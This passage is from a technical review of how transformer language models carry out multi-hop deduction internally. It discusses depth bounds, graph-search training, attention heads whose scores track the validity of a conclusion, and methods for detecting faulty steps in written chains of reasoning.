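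Guo, Zhu and colleagues used whole competing chains as distractors in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025). One of their prompts places a species in a genus and the genus in a family, does the same for a second, unrelated species, and asks for the family of the first. Adding the second chain halved the probability that Llama-2-7B gave to the right family and made the wrong family about as likely, so the model narrowed the answer to the two families but did not distinguish between them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly with one distracting chain but did better than Llama-2-7B with several.

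The researchers then trained a three-layer model with one head per layer on five interleaved chains of arbitrary symbols. Given A and a set of premises that included A→B and B→C, the model had to output C. For the first 400 or so training steps, it learned only to guess among the five chain ends. After about 800 steps, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%.

The guessing mechanism adds the symbols on the right-hand side of each premise and subtracts those on the left. B occurs once on each side, so it cancels, and C remains. This identifies the end of some chain without connecting it to A. When the prompt contains only one chain, though, that end is always the right answer, since all the intermediate symbols cancel. Like the polarity shortcut, such a mechanism would give stable accuracy at any depth as long as there are no distractors.

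After the jump, the model follows the chain. Layer 1 copies each left-hand symbol to the position of its right-hand partner, layer 2 uses A to find B, and layer 3 uses B to find C. This "sequential query" mechanism makes one hop per layer after the first, so it needs $k+1$ layers for $k$ hops. Skipping all the MLPs hardly changed the accuracy, so the attention heads perform essentially all of the deduction.

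Guo and colleagues predicted that a model that had learned sequential queries would cope with any number of distracting chains. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, and the model then gave the right answer a high probability even with five chains in the prompt. They conclude that fine-tuning had installed the correct mechanism. The evidence is indirect because it comes from output probabilities, and other mechanisms that actually connect the premises would generalise equally well. It is also limited to prompts with exactly two hops.

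### Learning to search, and failing to

Trees and separate chains are unusually simple because no two paths lead to the same place. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) used graphs in which paths can branch and rejoin but never form a loop. Given a start and a goal, the model must name the next vertex on a path between them. This is equivalent to finding the next step of a proof from rules such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". Training went similarly when the prompts used such sentences.

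Whether the model learned to search depended on its training data. In randomly generated graphs, looking one or two steps ahead is usually enough, and a six-layer model trained on them did poorly when it had to look further. A model trained on examples in which every distance up to 20 steps was equally common was almost perfect. Another, trained on distances up to 12, also managed 13 and 14 but failed at longer ones.

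The successful models merge paths. Each vertex's position stores the set of vertices known to be reachable from it, and each layer combines these sets. If vertex 1 can reach vertex 3 and vertex 3 can reach vertex 5, the next layer adds vertex 5 to vertex 1's set. The sets can therefore double in size at every layer.

To reconstruct this algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed one input symbol at a time, kept the attention in earlier layers fixed, and measured whether a head's query-key dot product changed. In the deduction study, the same test would show which premises a "checkpoint" head's QK-score depends on.

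As the maximum graph size grew, the share of 14 training runs in which an eight-layer model mastered the task fell towards zero. For graphs of up to 31 vertices, Saparov and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how much training it needed to find the solution. Letting the model write out its search made the task learnable with only three layers, but larger graphs remained difficult. They leave open whether much larger models or a gradual curriculum would help.

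Performance also depends on the shape of the graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on graphs made of separate chains. Guo and colleagues used separate chains as distractors, so a model that searches one kind of graph well may still fail when the irrelevant premises form their own chains.

### How many layers a chain needs

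Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved how few layers are enough for a closely related task, in which the model makes a series of hops through a sequence. In each hop, it takes a symbol, finds that symbol's most recent earlier occurrence and moves to the symbol after it. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the final "a" leads to the "b" in seventh place, and that "b" leads to "c", so the two-hop answer is "c".

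For any number of hops $k$, and any sequence length $N$ with at most $N$ different symbols, there is a transformer with a causal mask and one head per layer that gives the correct answer with

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. The size of its vectors does not grow with $k$ or $N$. The proof assumes numbers with on the order of $\log N$ bits, and it lets each position apply any function at all to its own contents. It therefore counts only the rounds of communication between positions, and it says nothing about whether training will find the solution. Each hop also leads to earlier text, so the theorem does not directly cover premises in random order.

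The saving comes from repeated doubling. Take eight premises in proof order, A→B, B→C and so on up to H→I, followed by a question about A. Each layer joins connections that share a symbol, and the later of the two positions can always read the earlier one:

| Layer | What becomes available |
|---|---|
| 1 | A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F, F→G, G→H, H→I |
| 2 | A→C, C→E, E→G, G→I |
| 3 | A→E, E→I |
| 4 | A→I |
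| 5 | The position of the question looks up A and retrieves I |

(The network would form other connections, such as B→D, at the same time.) Five layers are enough, which matches the formula, whereas one hop per layer would take nine.

Sanford and colleagues also show that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$ if a well-known conjecture about parallel computing holds. This bound applies when $k$ is even and grows in proportion to a fixed power of $N$, no faster than $\sqrt{N}$, and the vector size times the number of heads per layer grows no faster than $k^{1-\epsilon}$ for some fixed $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The conjecture states that networks of machines with limited memory need a number of communication rounds proportional to $\log N$ to distinguish one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of $N/2$.

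Without assuming any conjecture, *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a lower bound for causal transformers with a constant number of layers, but its task composes more complicated functions than $k$-hop reasoning does. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), it seems to be an open question whether such a bound also holds for a task that directly matches $k$-hop reasoning.

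The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes the number of steps a model can perform implicitly as strictly limited by its depth. In a model of ordinary size, such as the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, one hop per layer would allow chains of 31 links, and doubling the number of links covered at each layer would in principle allow more than a billion. Tulchinskii and colleagues tested at most five hops, so the layer count gives no reason to doubt that a verdict on chains of that length could exist inside the model.

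Small networks can learn the doubling solution. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on tasks of up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, and the attention patterns resembled those in the proof. Guo and colleagues report that their model used sequential queries rather than doubling, which is more efficient in theory. The two findings are compatible because doubling has no advantage for two hops, where both methods need three layers.

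### What is left for the head that reads the verdict

The QK-score is a single dot product, so it can compare information already present at two positions but cannot carry out a series of steps. In the example with eight links, a head could at best perform the last join, by matching a query that contains A→E with a key that contains E→I. If neither vector contained information about the link C→D, reversing that premise could not change the score. So if the score correctly indicates whether a long chain is valid, and shortcuts are excluded, earlier layers must have already composed nearly all of the chain.

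Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a one-layer transformer can look up the single edge leaving a given vertex only if the product of its number of heads, vector size and bits of precision grows in proportion to the number of edges. For dense graphs with $N$ vertices, the product must be at least on the order of $N^2$. With two layers, a product on the order of $N \log N$ is enough for a complete depth-first search that writes down each move. With $k \ge 3$ layers, a transformer can also check before each move whether the goal is within $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps, which is nine steps for six layers. This last construction has no causal mask, unlike Llama and Qwen models.

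Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, looked for the intermediate results themselves. Their models decide whether a statement is provable from facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". In randomly generated problems, the number of times the queried statement occurred had a correlation of 0.43 with the correct answer. Vompa and Tammet reduced this to 0.08 by adding pairs of almost identical problems with opposite answers. They also removed the causal mask within the problem so that the order of the premises mattered less.

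Vompa and Tammet trained models with 8 to 128 layers on proofs of up to six steps. As the number of layers grew, immediate answers became about as accurate as answers after written steps for proofs of up to six steps, but written reasoning remained better for longer ones. As depth increased, a probe also became better at identifying which intermediate statements were provable, from positions throughout the problem. A checkpoint would need this kind of information about each step. The probe shows that the information is readable, but Vompa and Tammet caution that their account of the algorithm is an interpretation.

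### Why longer prompts affect attention more than the QK-score

Distractors also make the prompt longer, which affects some heads more than others. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, distinguish heads that attend to a particular position from heads that attend to a particular symbol wherever it appears. They trained 12-layer models on two tasks with one to four hops. In one, the model must jump back the number of places given by each number, and in the other, it must match each letter with an earlier copy. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy on inputs of up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length. The number model barely generalised to longer inputs.

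Large models showed the same contrast in a one-hop version of the task without written reasoning. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 all scored above 65% on letters at length 100 and below 10% on numbers. Following rules about impuses and shumpuses means matching symbols, as in the letter task, so a deduction head should be the more robust kind.

Urrutia and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between a head's highest and second-highest attention scores. In their constructed positional head, this gap is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$ at length $n$. In their symbolic head, the gap shrinks only because of the rotation that encodes position. Without rotation, it stays above zero at any length.

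The QK-score omits both this rotation and the softmax, which spreads attention over more tokens as the prompt grows. Suppose the right token's attention score, after scaling, is 5 higher than every other token's. The right token gets $e^5/(e^5 + 20) \approx 88\%$ of the attention when there are 20 others, but only 13% when there are 1,000. The QK-score would be the same in both cases. A head's QK-score could therefore remain accurate with many distractors while the head passes on less of the relevant information. That would widen the gap between the answer indicated by the head's QK-score and the model's answer.

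### Predictions for a readout head

These mechanisms imply different locations for the first accurate heads. If a pretrained model makes one hop per layer, the lowest layer with an accurate head should move up by one for each additional hop. If it uses doubling, that layer should move up by one each time the deduction depth doubles. If the heads compare only the polarity of the last rule and the statement, the layer should stay the same. Tulchinskii and colleagues scored every head at each deduction depth from one to five, so their existing calibration scores would be enough to compare these possibilities.

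If a model follows a chain in either of these ways, its accuracy should also stay constant up to a limit and then drop sharply. The best heads in the deduction study mostly lose accuracy gradually from the first hop onwards, even though five hops are well within either limit. This suggests that pretrained models compose steps unreliably, or that they mix some composition with shortcuts.

The effect of distractors should depend largely on whether they form complete chains. If a model has only learned to guess among chain ends, a head that reads its state should be as likely to mark the end of a distracting chain as correct as it is the right one. A suitable test statement would be "The first species belongs to the second species' family." PrOntoQA-OOD has no such questions because the premises don't determine whether the statement is true.

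These results may not carry over to large models, for several reasons. The small networks were trained on millions of examples of one task, carefully balanced in the best cases, and Saparov and colleagues found that training mostly on short searches did not teach long ones. Ordinary text presumably contains few long deductions that a model must complete in a single pass. A pretrained model can also spread one step over many heads in the same layer, and Ma and Sojoudi note that large models seem to search approximately, using heuristics.

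Evidence on how pretrained models use their layers is also mixed. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier work in which the second half of the layers contributed much less than the first, with no sign that later layers combined the results of earlier hops. That earlier work averaged its measurements over all the tokens of an answer, so it could have missed composition at a single position, such as the end of a statement.

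The tasks in the experiments on trees, competing chains, graph search and rule-choosing heads differ from judging whether a conclusion follows. They always have a correct continuation, so a network can succeed without representing that something does not follow. Vompa and Tammet's models do have to recognise unprovable statements, and they needed both specially constructed counterexamples and many layers to do so reliably.

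## Checking the separate steps of a written chain of reasoning

A large model can write out the steps of a long deduction instead of completing it in a single pass. A checkpoint would then have to separate sound steps from unsound ones as the model writes them. The deduction study did not test this, because its prompts contained no written reasoning and it used each QK-score to judge one final statement. Other researchers have looked for error signals in written solutions, mostly in mathematics and only occasionally in logic.

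### QK-scores after written reasoning

The most direct sequel is *Think, Align, Select*, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop. Obozov and colleagues, who include Tulchinskii, used the QK-score to answer multiple-choice questions, choose among several written solutions and verify a single solution. Their questions came from MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and a variant of Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions). None of these benchmarks controls the number of hops or distractors. For each experiment, the researchers chose one head using separate calibration questions.

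The models answered the multiple-choice questions either at once or after reasoning in writing. In the second case, the query came from the token just before the answer, and the keys still came from the line breaks after the options. The accuracies on MMLU-Pro, in percent, were:

| Model | Output, at once | Best head, at once | Output, after reasoning | Best head, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
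| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8 | 33.4 | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.7 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13.5 | 27.3 | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.7 | 44.4 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16.6 | 49.3 | 35.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.6 | 41.3 | 36.1 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.4 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.2 | 44.4 | 37.7 | 37.2 |

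Without written reasoning, the best head was more accurate than the output in all eight models, by 19 points on average. After reasoning, it was more accurate in only three, and its average lead shrank to less than three points, mainly because the output improved. The best head became less accurate after reasoning in five of the eight models on MMLU-Pro and in six on the exam questions. Obozov and colleagues' tables therefore don't support the claim in their abstract that thinking first "systematically strengthens" the alignment between queries and keys.

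To test selection, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write eight solutions to each problem and kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions, 259 from MATH-500 and 182 from the exam. The head scored each solution by comparing the end of the problem with the end of the solution, and the researchers picked the highest-scoring solution. On MATH-500, this gave 53.8% accuracy, compared with 32.0% for a baseline based on consistency among the answers. A head chosen on the exam questions reached 40.2% on MATH-500. On the exam questions, the two heads scored 31.6% and 33.3%, about the same as the baseline's 31.8%.

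The large gain on MATH-500 might not come from checking steps. The key at the end of the problem is the same for all eight solutions, so the head ranks them by a linear readout of the model's state at their last tokens. That state may contain a judgement of the reasoning, but also simpler cues, such as whether the solution ended normally or broke off.

The verification experiment would be closest to a checkpoint. It compares a solution's score with a fixed threshold and uses the model's own judgement of its solution as the baseline. The paper describes this design but reports no results for it. The experiment would also judge each solution only as a whole, and the label would depend on the final answer, so a solution with a faulty step would count as correct if its final answer happened to be right.

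### What makes a written step correct

To find attention heads that judge reasoning steps, researchers need labelled steps, but they define a correct step in different ways. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the premises entail each step. Its tool, MATP, uses GPT-4o to translate the premises, steps and proposed conclusion into first-order logic. An automated theorem prover then labels each step true if the premises prove it, false if they refute it, and unknown if they do neither.

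The researchers collected solutions from ten models to 384 four-hop questions from PrOntoQA-OOD, 344 five-hop questions from ProofWriter and 355 questions from FOLIO. They labelled the steps by hand in 600 of the 10,830 solutions. MATP agreed well with these labels, with average F1 scores of 94.3, 91.2 and 84.4 out of 100 on the three benchmarks. (The F1 score falls when a method misses cases of a label or assigns the label wrongly.) GPT-4o, asked to judge the steps directly, scored below 50 on all three, partly because it rejected correct steps that skipped several hops. MATP failed to process only about 1% of the PrOntoQA-OOD and ProofWriter solutions but 32% of those for FOLIO, whose prose is harder to translate.

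MATP labels the statement in each step rather than the inference that led to it. It would therefore accept the fallacy from the example about Mira, "Every guild member pays dues, so Mira is a guild member", because other premises entail that she is one. To judge the whole chain, MATP collects the true steps that add something new and checks whether they entail the conclusion without the original premises. A solution that merely asserts the right conclusion would pass this test unless the preprocessing removes that sentence, because the conclusion is true and entails itself.

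Even with this lenient test, Zheng and colleagues found that right answers often came with flawed chains. More than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions on PrOntoQA-OOD had a correct answer, no faulty steps and a valid proof, while Llama-3.1-8B's solutions often lacked a valid proof despite the model's high accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got one question right by inventing a fact that the premises left open. Accuracy on the PrOntoQA-OOD sample means little, because every conclusion in it was true and a model could get full marks by always answering "true".

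*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) uses a stricter format, which would expose Mira's fallacy. Each step is a triple

$$a_t = (D_t, c_t, \rho_t),$$

where $D_t$ lists the statements that the step relies on, $c_t$ is its conclusion and $\rho_t$ the rule of inference. A checker can then ask whether this rule produces this conclusion from these statements alone. The paper uses the format to train a model to write proofs, so it doesn't look for a signal inside the network.

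A step can also be bad because it doesn't lead toward the answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) looks for the step at which a solution becomes unrecoverable. It estimates this by having the model continue many times from each point and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. By this standard, the failure could be a valid step that takes the solution in a useless direction, and an invalid step could be harmless if the model later corrects it.

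*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses a label that matches neither standard. After every step, its PrOntoQA probes predict whether the final conclusion is true, which a probe could do perfectly without detecting a faulty step.

MATP's data would make it fairly easy to test the "checkpoint" heads directly. Three of its ten models (the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat models and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) also appear to be in the deduction study, and PrOntoQA-OOD is the main benchmark in both. Researchers could present each written step as the statement, compute the QK-scores of the heads already selected and compare the results with MATP's labels. Adding fallacious steps with true conclusions would then show whether the scores depend on the validity of the inference or only on the truth of its conclusion.

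### Heads that detect arithmetic errors

The best evidence of heads that check a written solution comes from addition. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short word problems with a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The model had to say whether the solution was valid. All sums lay between 10 and 19, and so did the wrong numbers. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a model both rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct one:

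| Where the error is | Example | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation only | 5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples | 60.5 | 99.0 | 87.7 | 89.5 |
| Final answer only | 5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples | 59.0 | 98.5 | 86.4 | 89.4 |
| Both | 5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples | 12.4 | 3.4 | 12.3 | 41.0 |

The models did well only when the two numbers in the solution disagreed. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B caught almost all single errors but missed nearly all repeated ones.

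To find the mechanism, Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated the effect of each connection between components with a fast approximation of activation patching. They did this separately for eight sentence templates, each with thousands of pairs of faulty and correct solutions. Between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce each model's preference between "valid" and "invalid". Most of the important ones lay in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer.

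Several heads compare digits. When the number of apples in the answer matches the result of the equation, head 2 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B attends strongly from both digits of the answer to the corresponding digits of the result. When the numbers differ, it attends strongly only from the first digit, which is always 1 in this dataset. The researchers call heads like this "consistency heads". Other heads instead attend strongly to digits that don't match.

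The consistency heads also affect the verdict. The researchers took solutions with the same error in both places and replaced the attention patterns of a few heads (six in Qwen2.5-1.5B) with those from solutions whose error was only in the equation. The models then detected many more of the errors, while doing the same to an equal number of other heads had much less effect. But the researchers also multiplied the new patterns by a factor of 3.1 to 3.4, so the experiment shows that the heads can control the verdict when amplified, not how much they contribute at their normal strength.

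All four models always predicted the correct sum when given the equation up to the equals sign. But they finish computing the sum in the upper layers, where a linear probe can read it. The consistency heads are in lower layers, so they can't use the result. Phi-3-Mini, where the probe was already fairly accurate in the middle layers, was also the best at detecting repeated errors.

A further intervention supports this explanation. The researchers copied Qwen2.5-1.5B's residual stream at the first digit of the equation's result in layer 22 and added it at the second digit in layer 1. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 points. A general bias towards answering "invalid" couldn't explain this gain, because the model also had to accept the correct solution in each pair. The same kind of transfer produced significant improvements in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini.

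These heads resemble checkpoints in that they check something the text has already stated, and changing their activity changes the verdict. But they test whether two numbers agree, not whether the calculation is right. The equivalent for deduction would be a head that checks whether a category in one step also appears in the step before. It would pass every step after an invented fact, as long as those steps repeated the fact accurately. The study covers only single-digit addition in small models and doesn't show that such heads exist for deduction.

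Heads can also respond to properties of a step other than its correctness. According to *ATTNPO* (2026), some heads in the middle and late layers attend more to essential reasoning steps than to redundant ones while the model writes its final solution. Most heads ranked pairs of steps this way no better than chance, and combining several good heads helped only slightly. This signal comes from single heads and concerns single steps, but it measures a step's relevance, which does not determine whether the step is correct.

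Other heads contribute to errors instead of detecting them. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) identified heads that promote wrong tokens at critical points in longer chains of reasoning. When the experimenters removed these heads, the heads behind correct predictions determined the output. This resembles the error correction in the syllogism circuit of GPT-2 Medium, except that there one of the model's own heads counteracts others.

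### Error signals across the whole network

Even if no single head shows whether a step is correct, that information might still be spread across the network. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to detect faulty steps from the pattern of activity that produced them. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct evaluate Boolean expressions (built from "and", "or" and "not") and arithmetic expressions, and solve the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

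The researchers used two methods to label the steps in the first two tasks. Llama 3.3 70B judged each step, and a program checked whether the expression still had its original value after the step. They kept a step only if both methods gave the same label. The program can't catch every error, especially in Boolean expressions, because these have only two possible values and a wrong simplification can easily leave the value unchanged. For GSM8K, whose steps are in ordinary language, they used only Llama's labels.

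The researchers also checked the judge on about 700 steps from the two synthetic tasks. Its labels matched the human consensus 84.1% of the time, while the human annotators agreed with one another 87.3% of the time. Most disagreements were about steps after a first error, where a calculation can be correct in itself but start from a wrong number. The researchers therefore discarded everything after the first incorrect step in each solution. This makes the labels clearer but removes the steps on which a check for local validity would differ from a check for truth.

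To trace the computation, Zhao and colleagues replaced each MLP with a "transcoder", which is trained to approximate the MLP's output using 131,072 features, at most 128 of them active at once. For the last token of each step, they built a graph of how the input tokens and active features influence the model's next-token prediction. They summarised each graph with numbers such as the count of active features, their strength, their distribution over the layers and the density of the connections. A classifier made of many small decision trees then used these numbers to predict whether the step was correct.

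They measured its success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares classifiers trained on different tasks with the best simpler method for each task:

| Steps tested | Best simpler method | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
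|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 58.8% | 75.9% | 61.6% | 45.8% | 65.2% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 69.6% | 92.5% | 55.1% | 90.5% |
| GSM8K | 62.6% | 44.4% | 57.0% | 70.2% | 70.6% |

The graph clearly adds information when the classifier was trained on the same kind of task. The simpler methods in the table use only the model's output scores, and linear probes on the residual stream reached 53% to 56%. But the signal transfers poorly to other tasks. A classifier trained on GSM8K ranked Boolean steps slightly worse than chance, and only the one trained on arithmetic beat the simpler methods on an unseen task, which was also the Boolean one. This is hard to reconcile with a general mechanism that recognises invalid reasoning. The classifier more likely learned signs of error specific to each task.

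Calling the structure a "graph" may also overstate how much its shape matters. On arithmetic, leaving out all the measures of shape lowered the AUROC only from 92.5% to 90.9%, while leaving out the strength and influence of the nodes lowered it to 88.3%.

Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, so even a classifier with a high AUROC raises many false alarms. At the threshold that catches 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier also flags 37.1% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 steps, it would flag about 114 of the 120 wrong ones and about 3,660 correct ones, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument and consider it too computationally intensive for routine checking.

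The researchers also used the graph to repair an error. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. The researchers found a highly active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then added 7 first and got the correct answer, 147. In another case, strengthening a feature corrected the solution. These examples show that a feature helped cause an error, but not that the model had detected the error. Suppressing the multiplication feature would presumably be harmful where multiplication was the right next step.

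Other work finds an error signal even before a mistake appears in the text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe of the model's internal state after the first step predicted with an AUROC of 0.79 whether the solution would fail, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read the same step as text. The finding held for nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. A signal this early may partly reflect how difficult the problem is for the model. It can't be an evaluation of a later faulty step, which hasn't been written yet.

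The same paper describes the signal as a diagnostic readout rather than a causal lever. When the researchers transplanted internal states from correct solutions into wrong ones, the text became incoherent and accuracy dropped to zero. That rules out an easy repair, but a transplant that destroys the text is a poor test of whether the model normally uses the signal. *COMPASS* (2026) finds a direction that separates a model's correct attempts from its incorrect ones, and reports that many individual heads encode correctness but remarkably few carry it to the output. A head with an excellent QK-score could therefore easily encode correctness without carrying it to the output.

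### Changing how heads read the rules

A model might also avoid faulty steps if its heads attended to the premises better. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue tested this idea on logic benchmarks in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (January 2026). The prompts number the rules, and the model cites those numbers as it writes out its deductions, as in the same team's experiments on heads that select facts and rules.

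The researchers sorted heads by the shape of their attention patterns. "Anchor" heads mostly attend from a token to itself, which preserves information, and "copy" heads reproduce a span of text, for example when the model adds a new fact to its list. Both kinds produce diagonal lines in a grid of attention weights, so the researchers selected every head in which more than 30% of the strong connections continue diagonally, usually 7% to 20% of all heads. The selection requires no labels and doesn't depend on whether a head helps the model answer correctly.

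In the selected heads, the method changes the attention scores between a rule's label, such as "Rule14", and the words of the rules. If $S_{ij}$ is the original score, the new one is

$$S'_{ij} = \begin{cases} S_{ij} + c \cdot \text{median}(S) + b & \text{for words of the same rule} \\ -\infty & \text{for words of other rules,} \end{cases}$$

with $c = 1$ and $b = 0$ by default. The aim is to tie each label to its own rule and shut out the others. The change applies only while the model reads the prompt, not while it writes.

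It is unclear how much the first line of the formula contributes. Each label comes before its rule, so the causal mask already prevents the label from attending to the rule at that point. The extra weight can act only where a label occurs again, as in the worked examples, or where the words of a rule attend back to the label. With the default settings, it also strengthens a connection only if the median score is positive. Much of the effect may therefore come from blocking the other rules.

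The gains were modest. The table shows accuracy without and with the intervention, in percent:

| Model | ProofWriter (600 questions) | PrOntoQA (500) | Logical Deduction (300) | FOLIO (204) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.7 → 82.5 | 99.2 → 99.4 | 88.0 → 89.7 | 69.6 → 71.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 65.0 → 67.5 | 92.6 → 93.0 | 51.3 → 54.3 | 64.2 → 64.2 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 76.3 → 76.3 | 99.4 → 99.0 | 91.7 → 92.3 | 70.6 → 72.1 |

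Logical Deduction asks for the order of several objects. The largest gain on ProofWriter was 17 more correct answers out of 600, and Qwen3-32B's gain on PrOntoQA was a single question. With a more compact prompt, Qwen3-32B improved by four points on PrOntoQA (from 91.2%) and by more than four on FOLIO (from 70.6%), while OLMo-2-32B lost almost a point on PrOntoQA.

The choice of heads may not matter much. In both 32-billion-parameter models, accuracy also rose when the researchers instead changed every head or a different group, the heads that spread new facts to later text. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the smaller selection because it improved results more consistently across models and is less likely to disturb a model's other behaviour.

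The intervention helps many heads connect a label with the right rule, which can make the next step more likely to be sound, but it does not check whether any step is correct. Many of Phi-4's remaining errors on ProofWriter came from choosing the wrong rule or from mismatching the question with the derived facts at the end, and the method checks for neither kind of error.
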